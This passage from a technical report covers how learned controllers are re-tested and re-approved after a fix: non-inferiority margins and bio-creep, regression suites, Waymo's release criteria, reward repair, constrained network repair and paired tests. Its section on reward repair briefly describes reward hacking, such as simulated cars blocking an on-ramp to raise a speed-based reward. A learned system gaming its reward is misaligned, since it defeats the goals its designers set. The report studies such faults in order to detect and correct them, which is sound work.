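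Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the concern for coronary stents and heart valves, when trials compare each generation only with earlier ones and permit some loss every time. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two rules drug regulators use to choose a margin. A new treatment should keep part of the standard treatment's effect, typically at least half, and it should lose no more than is clinically acceptable. Whichever rule gives the narrower margin applies. But if three generations each kept half the effect of the one before, only an eighth of the original effect would remain. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug.

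Bio-creep can occur even if every update must improve at least one metric. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated updates to diagnostic software with two metrics, sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either metric and gained on at least one. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one metric and gained 1.25 on the other, and the metric that fell alternated from one update to the next. Two such updates in a row leave both metrics 1.25 points lower.

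When Feng and colleagues compared each update only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Comparing it with every version approved so far, or with the original alone, kept both at about 78%. In a second simulation, the proposals first improved and then alternated between decline and recovery. The original had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so later versions compared with it alone could lose most of their gains and still pass. Sensitivity ended at 74.9% when updates were compared only with the original and at 79.9% when they had to match all approved versions.

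The stricter rule delays good updates. When every proposal improved both metrics by 4 points, average sensitivity over the simulated period was 75.3% under this rule and 77.1% when proposals were compared only with the last version. Some of this delay came from the stricter statistical tests that Feng and colleagues used with the rule. The rule's protection also depends on stable conditions, a limit that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) set out to address. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of changing conditions, worse versions sometimes looked better than the approved one, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, lower than the 71.2% from never updating. Running all versions in the same frozen scenarios removes this source of error from the comparison, though conditions in actual use may still change.

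These weaknesses are a reason to combine the criteria. A new controller should meet the floor in every cell and overall, do no worse than a reference system if a suitable one exists, and stay within the margin of every approved version. The ACAS X rule requires equal or better performance on every metric, which leaves no margin to accumulate, but a controller that is just as good can fail it through chance variation alone.

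### What belongs in the regression suite

Most of the regression suite should consist of *nominal cases*, the ordinary conditions in which the controller spends most of its time. Engineers working on a rare failure can easily neglect these cases, and a small loss of performance in them affects the most users. The suite also needs cases at the *edges of the envelope*, such as the longest trip, the lowest permitted battery charge, the dimmest light, and combinations of these. Performance often drops there first, and such cases are rare in a random sample of ordinary use.

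The suite should also include every failure that engineers have fixed, because a later change can bring it back. For each one, they should store the full starting state and some nearby variations, since a network may learn the exact case and still fail when the robot starts ten centimetres to the left. One tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions. A single repeatable test can't capture a failure like that, so the team has to add a group of similar cases and count how many fail.

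Old failures added to the test set should form a separate group because they change the total score. Suppose a controller passes 970 of 1,000 scenarios, or 97%. Engineers add 30 cases that it fails, and its score drops to 970 out of 1,030, or 94.2%. The retrained controller passes 25 of the new cases and 960 of the old ones, for a total of 985 out of 1,030, or 95.6%. The combined score has risen by more than a point, but the score on the original 1,000 scenarios has fallen by a point, to 96%.

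Some scenarios should stay hidden from the designers, who choose rewards and training examples with the visible scenarios in mind and may produce a fix that works only for those. People outside the design team should write the hidden scenarios to the same specification, run them and report only the result for each cell. If a controller scores 97% on the visible scenarios and 90% on the hidden ones, the designers have probably fitted the fix to the scenarios they knew. Overusing the hidden scenarios makes them less useful, because the designers learn something from every result.

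### Tests that work for more than one policy

Automated methods can produce thousands of test cases by searching for situations in which a particular policy fails, but these cases may be poor tests of the next policy. In the game Breakout, Betten and colleagues collected situations that one trained policy failed but another could solve. Twenty other strong policies failed only 23.5% of them on average, compared with 87.7% in Space Invaders. How well such tests transfer to other policies therefore depends heavily on the task.

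Betten and colleagues' method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, runs each candidate test on a set of m policies and chooses tests by solvability, difficulty and diversity. It gives a test x the difficulty score

D(x) = f/m if f < m, and D(x) = 0 if f = m

where f is the number of policies that fail. With five policies, a test that defeats four of them scores 0.8, while one that defeats all five scores 0 because it may be impossible. The method would also discard a test that is possible but too hard for every policy in the set.

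To keep the tests diverse, it places each one on a two-dimensional grid. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ as they play, and the other measures the policies' confidence in their actions. Only the test with the highest difficulty score in each square stays in the suite.

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games, then used 15 of the strongest to select tests and another 20 to judge the result. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. When the tests came from an existing search tool, selecting them with multiple policies instead of one raised the average failure rate by about 5 to 17 percentage points. The gain was about 6 to 23 points when the search aimed from the start for tests that were difficult for all 15 policies. The check for solvability also mattered, because in Space Invaders none of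 the selection policies could pass more than half of the situations that had defeated the single policy, and they suspect that many such tests are impossible.

They compared the grid with a plain list of the 2,500 most difficult cases. In Space Invaders, the grid's tests led policies through about 31 distinct observations per test, compared with 2.3 for the list. In Asterix, a game of collecting gold and avoiding enemies, a single policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the list, while passes on the grid's tests were spread almost evenly across policies. In Breakout, the grid covered slightly fewer observations than the list.

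The computation required grows in proportion to the number of selection policies, but each added policy brings less benefit. With m policies, the highest possible score is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.8 for five policies, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. The measured failure rates levelled off in a similar way.

The main limitation for re-certification is that all the policies for a game came from the same training script. The experiments show that tests can carry over from one training run to another, but none of them changed the reward. A team could add policies trained under several rewards to its selection set. It should also keep the selected tests separate from the nominal cases. In one experiment, the judging policies failed 91.7% of the selected tests in the submarine game Seaquest, so requiring 95% success on such tests would be meaningless. Comparing the new controller with earlier versions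 on the same tests would still be useful.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, uses twelve criteria to decide whether a new version may go into service. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies its readiness analysis before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicle platforms. In a September 2026 post, Waymo (2026) still referred readers to a paper for the acceptance criteria in use.

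| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Completion of hazard analyses and of the safety measures that follow from them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Measurable tests for every requirement, and the risk from any that lack a pass |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver when other road users cause a conflict |
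| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of and performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
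| Conservative severity estimates | Resolution of software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Resolution of remaining risks above "very low" within set times |
| Field safety | Continuous monitoring, with power to suspend the service |

Waymo's criteria combine floors, a reference system and comparison with earlier versions. In collision avoidance testing, the reference is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how these tests put the car in urgent situations where another road user does something surprising. Waymo rates the car as better than, as good as or worse than the model in each scenario, then adds up the results by group. Each group has its own minimum score, much like a floor for each cell. For predicted collision risk, Waymo compares the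 new release with human drivers and with previous releases. The criterion for impeded progress is also useful, because a car could avoid many collisions by stopping whenever it was uncertain.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. Specialists propose them, a steering committee reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them and later decides on the release. No criterion takes formal priority in that decision, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. The board can approve a version with conditions, such as a limit on total mileage or a gradual introduction city by city. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one reliable number.

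Their paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't check whether a release met them or whether they became easier over time. An external audit provides some assurance. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025) quotes Waymo's statement that the inspection company TÜV SÜD reviewed its safety policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme met industry guidance and an international standard. The audit covered how Waymo manages its safety evidence, not whether the required level of safety is high enough.

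### When criteria may change

Engineers sometimes have good reason to revise a criterion. They may discover a new hazard, such as a patient's new dog that sleeps in the corridor. The metric may be wrong, as when the scratching robot's score did not account for dangerous force. Or the owner may want a wider envelope, so that the care robot also works on a second floor. None of these reasons depends on how the new controller scored.

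The team must make any revision to the acceptance criteria before it sees the new results. Suppose a new controller is no better than the old one but has a 10% chance of looking better on each of ten independent metrics. The chance that it looks better on at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a team that chose its metric afterwards could pick that one. If the team learns only from the results that a criterion needs revising, it should record the reason, revise the criterion and apply it to the next candidate, with new held-out scenarios. It can still stop the current candidate immediately if it discovers a new danger.

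The team has to test both the old and the new controller against the revised criterion. Suppose the team adds a limit on how hard the care robot may bump into furniture, and the new controller exceeds it in 6 trials out of 100. If the old controller exceeded it in 1, the change to the reward or training data probably caused a regression. If the old controller also exceeded it in 6, the change is probably not the cause, and the team has to ask whether the old controller should stay in use. The team should also report results under the original criteria, so that tightening one criterion does not hide the loosening of another.

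Waymo often introduces new criteria for information only and makes them part of the formal review after they have matured. This gives the company time to learn how a metric behaves before a release depends on it. This trial period should not delay action on a serious hazard.

US medical regulation gives manufacturers less freedom to revise criteria on their own. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks a manufacturer to describe its planned updates, how it will develop and validate them, and their expected impact. The agency reviews this plan with the device. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the listed updates without a new submission. If an update cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer has to return to the agency.

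## Choosing a fix: reward terms, training data or constrained repair

Once the acceptance criteria are set, engineers choose a fix that removes the failure and changes as little else as possible. They can change the reward or the training data, adjust the network's parameters directly under constraints, or leave the network alone and correct its output while it runs.

### Changing a weight, adding a term or forbidding an action

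The care robot whose wheels sometimes catch on the living-room rug shows how the reward options differ. At one point per step, the trip across the rug costs 6 from the charging station and 4 from the living room, and the corridor costs 9 and 11. If crossing the rug costs a further p points, the robot prefers the corridor when

6 + p > 9, or p > 3, from the charging station

4 + p > 11, or p > 7, from the living room

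A penalty of 2 changes nothing, and the earlier penalty of 5 lies between the two thresholds. A penalty of 8 keeps the robot off the rug altogether, but the trips then take nine and eleven steps, which exceeds the time limit of eight. No value of p stops only the living-room crossings, because the detour from the living room is longer.

A new reward term can work better if its condition describes the fault more closely. Suppose the wheels catch only at full speed. Engineers could then penalise fast driving on the rug but not slow driving. If slowing down takes one extra step and the penalty is larger than 1, the robot crosses slowly. It needs seven steps from the charging station and five from the living room, so it arrives on time from both. This only works if the robot's sensors can detect where the rug begins.

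Engineers can also forbid an action by removing it from the controller's choices, as the developers of ACAS X did with a second reversal of an advisory. A ban works like an infinite penalty that nothing else in the reward can outweigh, which is appropriate if nothing could justify the action. In the care robot's home, a ban on crossing the rug causes the same late arrivals as a penalty of 8. But if someone leaves a wheelchair in the corridor, the ban stops the robot from reaching the bed, whereas a robot with a finite penalty would still cross the rug.

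### How experts do by trial and error

Engineers rarely work out such thresholds. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of the 24 practitioners used trial and error. The same team tested how well this method works with 30 people from four US research universities, including 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a thorough course in it. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for the small world with food in one corner and water in another. They had to train at least three agents and submit their best combination, with a bonus of $10 for the ten best results.

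Booth and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for each submitted reward, so that luck in training would not affect their judgment of it. They counted a reward as valid if this policy avoided hunger as well as the best policy for a reward of one point per step without hunger. They repeated this for all 12 placements of food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners, where the other 16 (53%) did not encode the task.

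One participant's reward gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 point for being neither. When food and water were close together, the best policy went back and forth between them. When they were in opposite corners, the best policy stayed at the water and collected 0.5 points per step. Testing only with food and water close together would not have revealed this problem.

Booth and colleagues attribute most such errors to how participants thought about reward. Of the 30 participants, 83% rated each condition by how good it seemed on its own, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. Almost all of them added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn without them.

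The experiment also looked for *overfitting*, meaning that a reward suits one algorithm or group of settings but does worse than an alternative across a wider range. Booth and colleagues retrained every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if an abandoned reward beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode. Of the 22 eligible participants, 15 (68%) overfitted. Another eight were ineligible because they had tried only one reward or had submitted one that was invalid even in the easy placements. One participant abandoned a reward that led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode under one algorithm and submitted one that led to 0.2.

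The 68% figure is weaker evidence than the 53% figure. The retraining didn't use each participant's own algorithm and settings, so it shows that many people dropped a reward that was better under some standard algorithm, but not whether their final choice was best for their own. Both figures come from one toy world and one-hour sessions, mostly with students. Booth and colleagues shrank the grid after the first 12 participants struggled. A professional team has more time, but its tasks are harder and it may have no exact task metric.

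A larger computational experiment supports the finding on overfitting. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by task metric, and repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Across four algorithms and 107 reward functions, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. An engineer who finds a good weight and then changes the learning rate therefore has little reason to assume the weight is still good. Engineers should keep the algorithm and its settings fixed while they compare rewards, and any later change to them needs the same tests as a change of reward.

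### Repairing a reward from feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate part of the trial and error. Their method keeps the engineer's reward and learns a correction g for each transition:

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_old(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

It first trains a policy on the current reward. A judge then compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, such as an earlier controller or a simple hand-written one, and says which run of each pair is better. A network fits g to these preferences, and the cycle starts again with the corrected reward. The fit assumes that the judge prefers run A to run B with probability

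P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the total corrected reward of a run. With equal totals the probability is 0.5, and with a lead of 2 points for A it is 0.88.

The preferences alone don't determine the correction. If the old reward ranks A above B and the judge prefers B, either raising the reward for B or lowering the reward for A would repair the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add penalties that keep the correction g close to zero on pairs the old reward already ranked correctly and on the preferred run of each wrongly ranked pair. The correction then mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the judge rejected and leaves the rest of the reward as it was. The penalties weaken as more preferences come in.

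They tested the method in four simulations with known faults. In one, the old reward was based on the average speed of traffic, and the trained cars blocked a motorway on-ramp to keep the traffic already on the motorway moving. In another, a controller gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes under a reward that put the cost of treatment ahead of health. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, often with far fewer preferences. However, all the preferences came from a computer rather than people, and were generated from the true reward with some random error. In a small grid world, performance dropped when they doubled this error, which is enough to reduce a judge's accuracy from 90% to 75%.

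A repaired reward also has to work for policies other than the one that helped to produce it. McKinney and colleagues found learned rewards that did not in their running-robot experiments, and their experiments in a small two-room world show one way this happens. The true reward was for staying in the inner room, and the first policy mostly stayed there, so the preferences contained little information about the outer room, and the reward network accidentally gave some places there high values. When they froze a single reward network and calculated new policies for it, some did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward close to zero. When they averaged five reward networks, the accidental high values were lower and every new policy did at least as well as the first. They caution that what helps in such small experiments may not help in larger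 tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore froze their repaired rewards and trained new policies with other random seeds. In the traffic, pandemic-control and insulin simulations, the new policies performed close to the best achievable level. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. For re-certification, the length of training is therefore part of the fix. Training the insulin controller for longer, even with the same reward and data, produces a new controller that may be worse.

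The retraining check measures the average true reward over all runs, so it could miss a regression in a single cell. A theorem in the same paper is also limited to average performance. Under idealised conditions, including noise-free preferences, it guarantees that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well on average as the reference policy.

### Adding failure examples

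Engineers can leave the reward unchanged and add training examples of the situation that went wrong. The most useful examples show what the controller should have done, but someone has to produce them. Records of the failure need no extra work to collect, and engineers can use them to train the controller simply to avoid what it did. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *FAR* on robot arms that try again after a failure without anyone resetting the scene.

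The full method finds the actions after which the estimated value of the situation fell most. It samples alternatives from the current policy, discards those that are almost the same as the failed action or very far from it, and keeps the ones with the highest estimated value. Ten short training steps then make these alternatives more likely than the failed actions. Over six simulated settings with up to five attempts each, the arms succeeded in 74.9% of trials, compared with 68.3% for retries without training and 61.3% when the policy learned only from failed actions.

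Most of that loss came from one task, opening a door, where success fell from 80.7% to 44.0%. In the other five settings, learning from failures alone averaged 64.8%, no better than the 65.9% from simple retries. This is probably because a failed example rules out one action but doesn't show which of the others is right. Learning only from the better alternatives reached 72.9%, so those alternatives accounted for most of the improvement. Hao and colleagues tested each policy only on the task it was retrying, so they didn't measure whether the extra training damaged other skills.

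With either kind of example, engineers also have to decide where training starts. *Fine-tuning* continues from the old network. It takes less computation and begins with all the old behaviour in place, but anything the new examples don't cover can drift. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together trains on every situation from the beginning, but the new network has to relearn everything, and no cell can count as unaffected. It also requires the complete old data set and, if the reward is learned, risks the failure that McKinney and colleagues found.

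### Plausible fixes that make things worse

A fix based on a sensible diagnosis can still backfire. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) reports how often this happens in a system where a language model reads a record of a small controller at work, explains what went wrong and rewrites the controller's parameters. Because the model directly edits simple formulas or tables instead of changing a reward, the backfire rates may not apply to reward changes in large networks.

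When the system applied every edit, 34% of 1,000 edits lowered the average reward in a pole-balancing task, and 31.6% did so in the game Pong. The model had only one run out of 20 to work from, which was not enough to show whether the fault in it was typical. When the model received the best, worst and median runs, 304 of 1,000 edits in pole balancing still lowered the reward. In 233 of these (76.6%), the model's reasoning referred to the worst run although the median run had gone better. Abu Hara and colleagues call this *salience bias*. In one Pong case, the controller averaged 2.95 points out of a possible 3, and its worst run scored 2. The model changed six parameters to correct that run, and the average fell to 0.15.

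Fewer edits backfired when the model received the median run along with statistics on all 20 runs, and was told to leave a strong controller nearly unchanged. Under these conditions, 13.7% of edits backfired in pole balancing and 12.4% in Pong. The edits were also smaller, but small edits are not always safe. In one case, the model changed two of ten parameters by 0.2 and 0.3, and the average reward dropped from 436 to 173.

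The system tests the old and new versions and keeps the better one, so it discarded that edit. In all ten test environments, this gave higher average rewards than accepting every edit. But the comparison uses the average, so an engineering team would have to compare the versions cell by cell instead. The team should also find out how often a failure occurs before fixing it, because a striking failure in one run of 20 may not justify changing a controller that works in the other 19.

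### Repair with preservation

Most of these methods check for damage after making the change. Lu and colleagues designed Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair, which rejects damaging changes as it goes. It adjusts the network's parameters directly, without a new reward or new training examples.

The method needs a score ρ for every run. The score is zero or higher if the run succeeds and negative if it fails, and its size reflects how clearly the run succeeded or failed. In the main experiment, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and ρ is the smallest distance it keeps from either limit. A run that comes as close as 12 metres to the pipe scores 2, and one that strays to 9.5 metres scores −0.5.

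Before the repair, a program called a *verifier* tries to prove, for each region of starting points, that all of the infinitely many starts in it succeed. A region without a proof may still be fine, because the calculation is conservative. Lu and colleagues also simulate 100 random starts in each region. The two checks sort the regions into those that were verified, those that passed sampling without a proof, and those in which at least one sampled start failed.

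Writing π for the old controller and π′ for the new one, the objective is to

maximise the number of failing regions in which every sampled start succeeds under π′

subject to every region verified under π also being verified under π′

A count like this is hard to optimise directly, because most small changes to the network leave it the same. The algorithm therefore works on one failing region at a time and tries to raise

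E = (average ρ in the region under repair) + λ · (average of log ρ over the protected starts)

The second part is a *log barrier*. For a protected start, the logarithm of ρ is 0 at ρ = 1, about −2.3 at ρ = 0.1 and about −4.6 at ρ = 0.01, so the loss grows increasingly fast as a run approaches failure. The logarithm is undefined for negative ρ, so the algorithm substitutes a fixed low value such as −1,000. The factor λ, which Lu and colleagues set to 1, weights protection relative to repair.

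The barrier is an average, so it can't protect every start. In the vehicle experiment, the protected set began with 141 regions of 100 starts each. If one of these 14,100 starts fails and contributes −1,000, the average falls by only about 0.07. An improvement of 0.1 in the region under repair would outweigh that.

For this reason the algorithm has a separate *safeguard step*. In each round, it adds a small random number to every parameter and recalculates E. A change that raises E becomes a candidate, and one that lowers E may still become one, with a probability that shrinks over the rounds, so that the search can escape local maxima. This is the simulated annealing in the method's name. The algorithm then rejects the candidate if ρ is negative for any protected start. After at most 100 rounds, it retests the remaining failing regions, adds any that now pass to the protected set and moves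 on to the region closest to success.

After the repair, the verifier checks every region again, because 100 successful starts don't prove that a whole region succeeds. The verifier would be too slow to use during the repair, since it took an average of 233 seconds per region for the vehicle, or about 130 hours of processor time for all 2,000 regions. A protected region could lose its proof in this final check even though all its sampled starts still succeed. This did not happen in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but they suggest repeating the repair with more samples or a larger λ if it does.

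The baseline for the method was the same search without protection. The second experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car has to get from a valley to a hilltop in 110 seconds.

| Controller | Verified | Passed sampling only | Failing | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | | |
| Vehicle, unprotected repair | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 | 9 |
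| Vehicle, protected repair | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | | |
| Mountain Car, unprotected repair | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 | 29 |
| Mountain Car, protected repair | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 | 0 |

For the vehicle, protecting verified regions did not reduce the number of repairs, since both methods repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions. Nine verified regions lost their proof after the unprotected repair, but there is no sign that the vehicle failed in them. After that repair, 166 regions contained a failure, exactly the number left unrepaired. Protection had a clearer benefit in Mountain Car. The unprotected repair left 334 of the original 523 failing regions unrepaired, but 363 regions failed afterwards, so 29 were new failures. At most 11 of those can have come from the group without proofs, so at least 18 had been verified before the repair.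 The protected repair avoided failures in verified regions but fixed 66 fewer regions.

The protection covered only the verified regions. In the vehicle experiment, another 963 regions had passed every sampled test but had not been verified, almost seven times as many as the method protected. None of them appears to have failed after the repair. In Mountain Car, 410 regions failed after the protected repair, and only 400 of those had failed before it. All the verified regions were still verified, so the repair apparently broke ten of the 11 regions that had only passed sampling.

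Engineers could protect those regions too, by including their sampled starts in the safeguard step. Lu and colleagues note that users can choose what to protect, such as all starts in the living room. Protecting more starts would probably allow fewer repairs. The method also depends on a verifier that can handle the controller, and the networks here had only two layers of 32 or 16 neurons. The verifier also needs a mathematical model of how the vehicle or car moves.

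### Replay and distance penalties

For larger networks, engineers usually have to rely on safeguards without proofs. One is *replay*, mixing stored cases that the old controller handled well into the new training data. Hao and colleagues do this when they train a robot over a longer period. They keep expert demonstrations, successful runs and failed runs in separate stores and train the policy only on the first two. They use the failed runs only to improve the value estimates.

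Replay protects the situations in the store, so engineers should fill it cell by cell. They can also control how often training draws on each cell. Even if new kitchen examples shrink the living room's share of the data, training can still take a third of each batch from the living room. After changing the reward, engineers have to recalculate the rewards stored with old runs, or the network will train on two conflicting objectives.

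Another safeguard is to penalise distance from the old policy. Training then maximises

J(π) − β · F(π, π_old)

where J is the expected total reward, F measures how differently the two policies act, for instance by KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This needs no stored examples of correct behaviour, only a working copy of the old policy.

Such a penalty preserves the old policy's faults along with its strengths. Suppose the old care robot loiters in the kitchen 99% of the time and heads for the door 1% of the time. In the kitchen, a new policy that always heads for the door has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, from the old one, while a policy that keeps loitering has almost none. The penalty is therefore largest for the change the engineers want. The engineers can avoid this by applying the penalty only in cells where the old controller met its criteria. The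 penalty then keeps the new policy close to the old one in the living room, while training can change the robot's behavior in the kitchen as far as the shared parameters allow.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that when a penalty applies everywhere, a strong one limits how much the new policy can improve on the reference policy, while a weak one lets training exploit faults in the reward. In their experiments, repairing the reward worked better than penalising distance from the reference policy. But they deliberately used weak reference policies, whereas a certified controller that fails in one room is a good reference almost everywhere else.

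Protection can also block a needed change completely. Lu and colleagues tried their safeguard with gradient ascent, a standard method that moves the parameters in the direction that increases E fastest. At all three step sizes they tried, every move made at least one protected start fail, so the safeguard rejected it and the method repaired nothing in either experiment. The random search repaired hundreds of regions under the same protection, so a blocked repair doesn't prove that no safe repair exists.

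A single network may be unable to satisfy every region, whatever its parameters. Lu and colleagues mention training a separate policy for each region and switching between them at run time, which takes a lot of memory. A larger network might also help. The team could instead remove the failing cell from the approved envelope, or accept a loss elsewhere as long as it stays within the margin the team set beforehand.

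### Overriding the output at run time

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add separate code that checks each output and replaces unsafe ones. Regressions can then occur only in runs where this code intervenes, because the controller otherwise behaves exactly as before. No retraining method guarantees this. The runs with interventions include false alarms, for instance if the sensor mistakes a dark floorboard for the edge of the rug.

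An override that only blocks actions can create a new failure. Suppose the code stops the care robot whenever it is about to drive onto the rug. The network then receives the same observation as before, so it outputs the same action, and the code stops the robot again. The robot stays in front of the rug until its time runs out. To prevent this, the override has to supply a useful alternative, such as turning back towards the corridor. Even then, it may bring the robot into situations that didn't occur in training. If the engineers had banned the crossing during training instead, the policy could have learned to take the corridor from the start.

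Lu and colleagues point out that an override leaves the error in the network, where it will persist if somebody reuses that network. The care robot's network, for example, might be reused in another robot model that lacks the extra code. An override is still a reasonable first response to a dangerous failure, because engineers can add it without waiting for retraining. When they retrain the network, they should test it with the override both on and off. The test with the override on shows how the robot will behave in use, but a network that would still steer the robot onto the rug could pass it.

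## Repeating the evaluation and reading the result

Once training with the fix has produced a new controller, engineers have to find out what else has changed. They work through five steps:

1. Freeze the new policy, so that it stays the same during and after the tests.
2. Run the old and the new controller on the same scenarios with the same random seeds.
3. Count the *fixed* cases, which only the new controller passes, and the *broken* cases, which only the old one passes.
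4. Compare every cell with its floor and its margin, which the team set before training.
5. Decide whether the new controller may go into use.

### Freezing the policy

The approval covers only the policy that the team tested, because training again with the same reward, data and code but another random seed would produce a different policy. Engineers therefore store the tested policy's parameters in a file and install exactly that file. If they train five policies under the new reward, they should choose the best one using the visible scenarios and put only that one through the final test.

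An evaluation tests the network together with the software that runs it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with compressed versions, which store numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. One model's accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 17.7% when its parameters were cut from 16 bits to 4. Much of this loss apparently came from a bug in the program running the model, because the drop was far smaller in another program. If a team tests a network on a workstation and then compresses it for the robot's onboard computer, it has not tested the controller it installs.

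### Running both controllers on the same scenarios

If the old and new controllers run on different scenarios, the new controller's scenarios may be easier. Using identical scenarios and seeds removes this source of error. The two runs still diverge once the controllers act differently, and the test is meant to measure the effect of those different actions.

A simulator can also give different results for the same controller. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated scenarios with identical actions by cars and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video-game engine. Positions deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres. The researchers considered 1 centimetre acceptable for testing in a city, and CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at no more than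 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision. Possible causes include time steps that depend on the computer's speed and parallel calculations that finish in a varying order.

Engineers should first run the old controller twice and compare the results. When Kübler and colleagues did this with a language model on about 25,000 test questions, 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. On a different type of graphics processor, 2.7% switched. In a suite of 1,000 scenarios, a rate of 1.3% would make 13 appear fixed or broken even though the controller hadn't changed. If the rate is high, the team can run each scenario several times and compare success rates.

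### A higher total with a serious regression

Suppose the old controller passes 970 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 980. The new controller passes 28 scenarios that the old one failed, but it fails 18 that the old one passed, and all 18 are in one cell of 50 scenarios.

| Scenarios | Both pass | Fixed | Broken | Both fail | Old pass rate | New pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 952 | 28 | 18 | 2 | 97% | 98% |
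| The affected cell (50) | 32 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 64% |
| All other cells (950) | 920 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 96.8% | 99.8% |

The usual test for paired results like these is *McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947. It ignores the 954 scenarios in which both controllers did equally well. If the change had made no difference overall, each of the other 46 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 is

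p = 2 · P(at most 18 heads in 46 tosses) ≈ 0.18

Researchers commonly treat a result as significant if p is below 0.05, so this one doesn't establish that the new controller is better overall. It also doesn't show the damage in one cell. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, the chance that all 18 changed cases in that cell would be breaks is (1/2)¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000.

The paired counts contain information that the totals lack. If the new controller had fixed ten cases and broken none, the totals would again be 970 and 980, but p would be 2 · (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. A test that treats the two totals as independent gives a p of about 0.15 for both outcomes. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for typical compressed language models, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

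They also looked for ways to detect a loss confined to one task. Their *pooled* test adds up fixes and breaks over all tasks, as in the calculation above. Their *max drop* test compares the most marked loss on any task with simulations of the worst loss that would occur by chance. In simulations, the pooled test worked best when the loss was spread over many tasks, and the max drop test when it affected only one. The choice of test mattered a lot for one compressed model, where the pooled test gave p = 0.21 and the max drop test gave p = 0.014. With 17 comparisons in the study, one result that low could still be chance.

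Engineers can also report the share of earlier successes that become failures under the new controller. In the example it is 18 out of 970, or 1.9%, and in the affected cell it is 36%. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for 14 robot policies in 8,000 pairs of simulated runs, but it changes the environment rather than the policy. Both runs in a pair begin with the same actions, then in one an object moves, the camera shifts or something else changes. The policies failed 20.8% to 56.1% of the episodes they had solved without the change.

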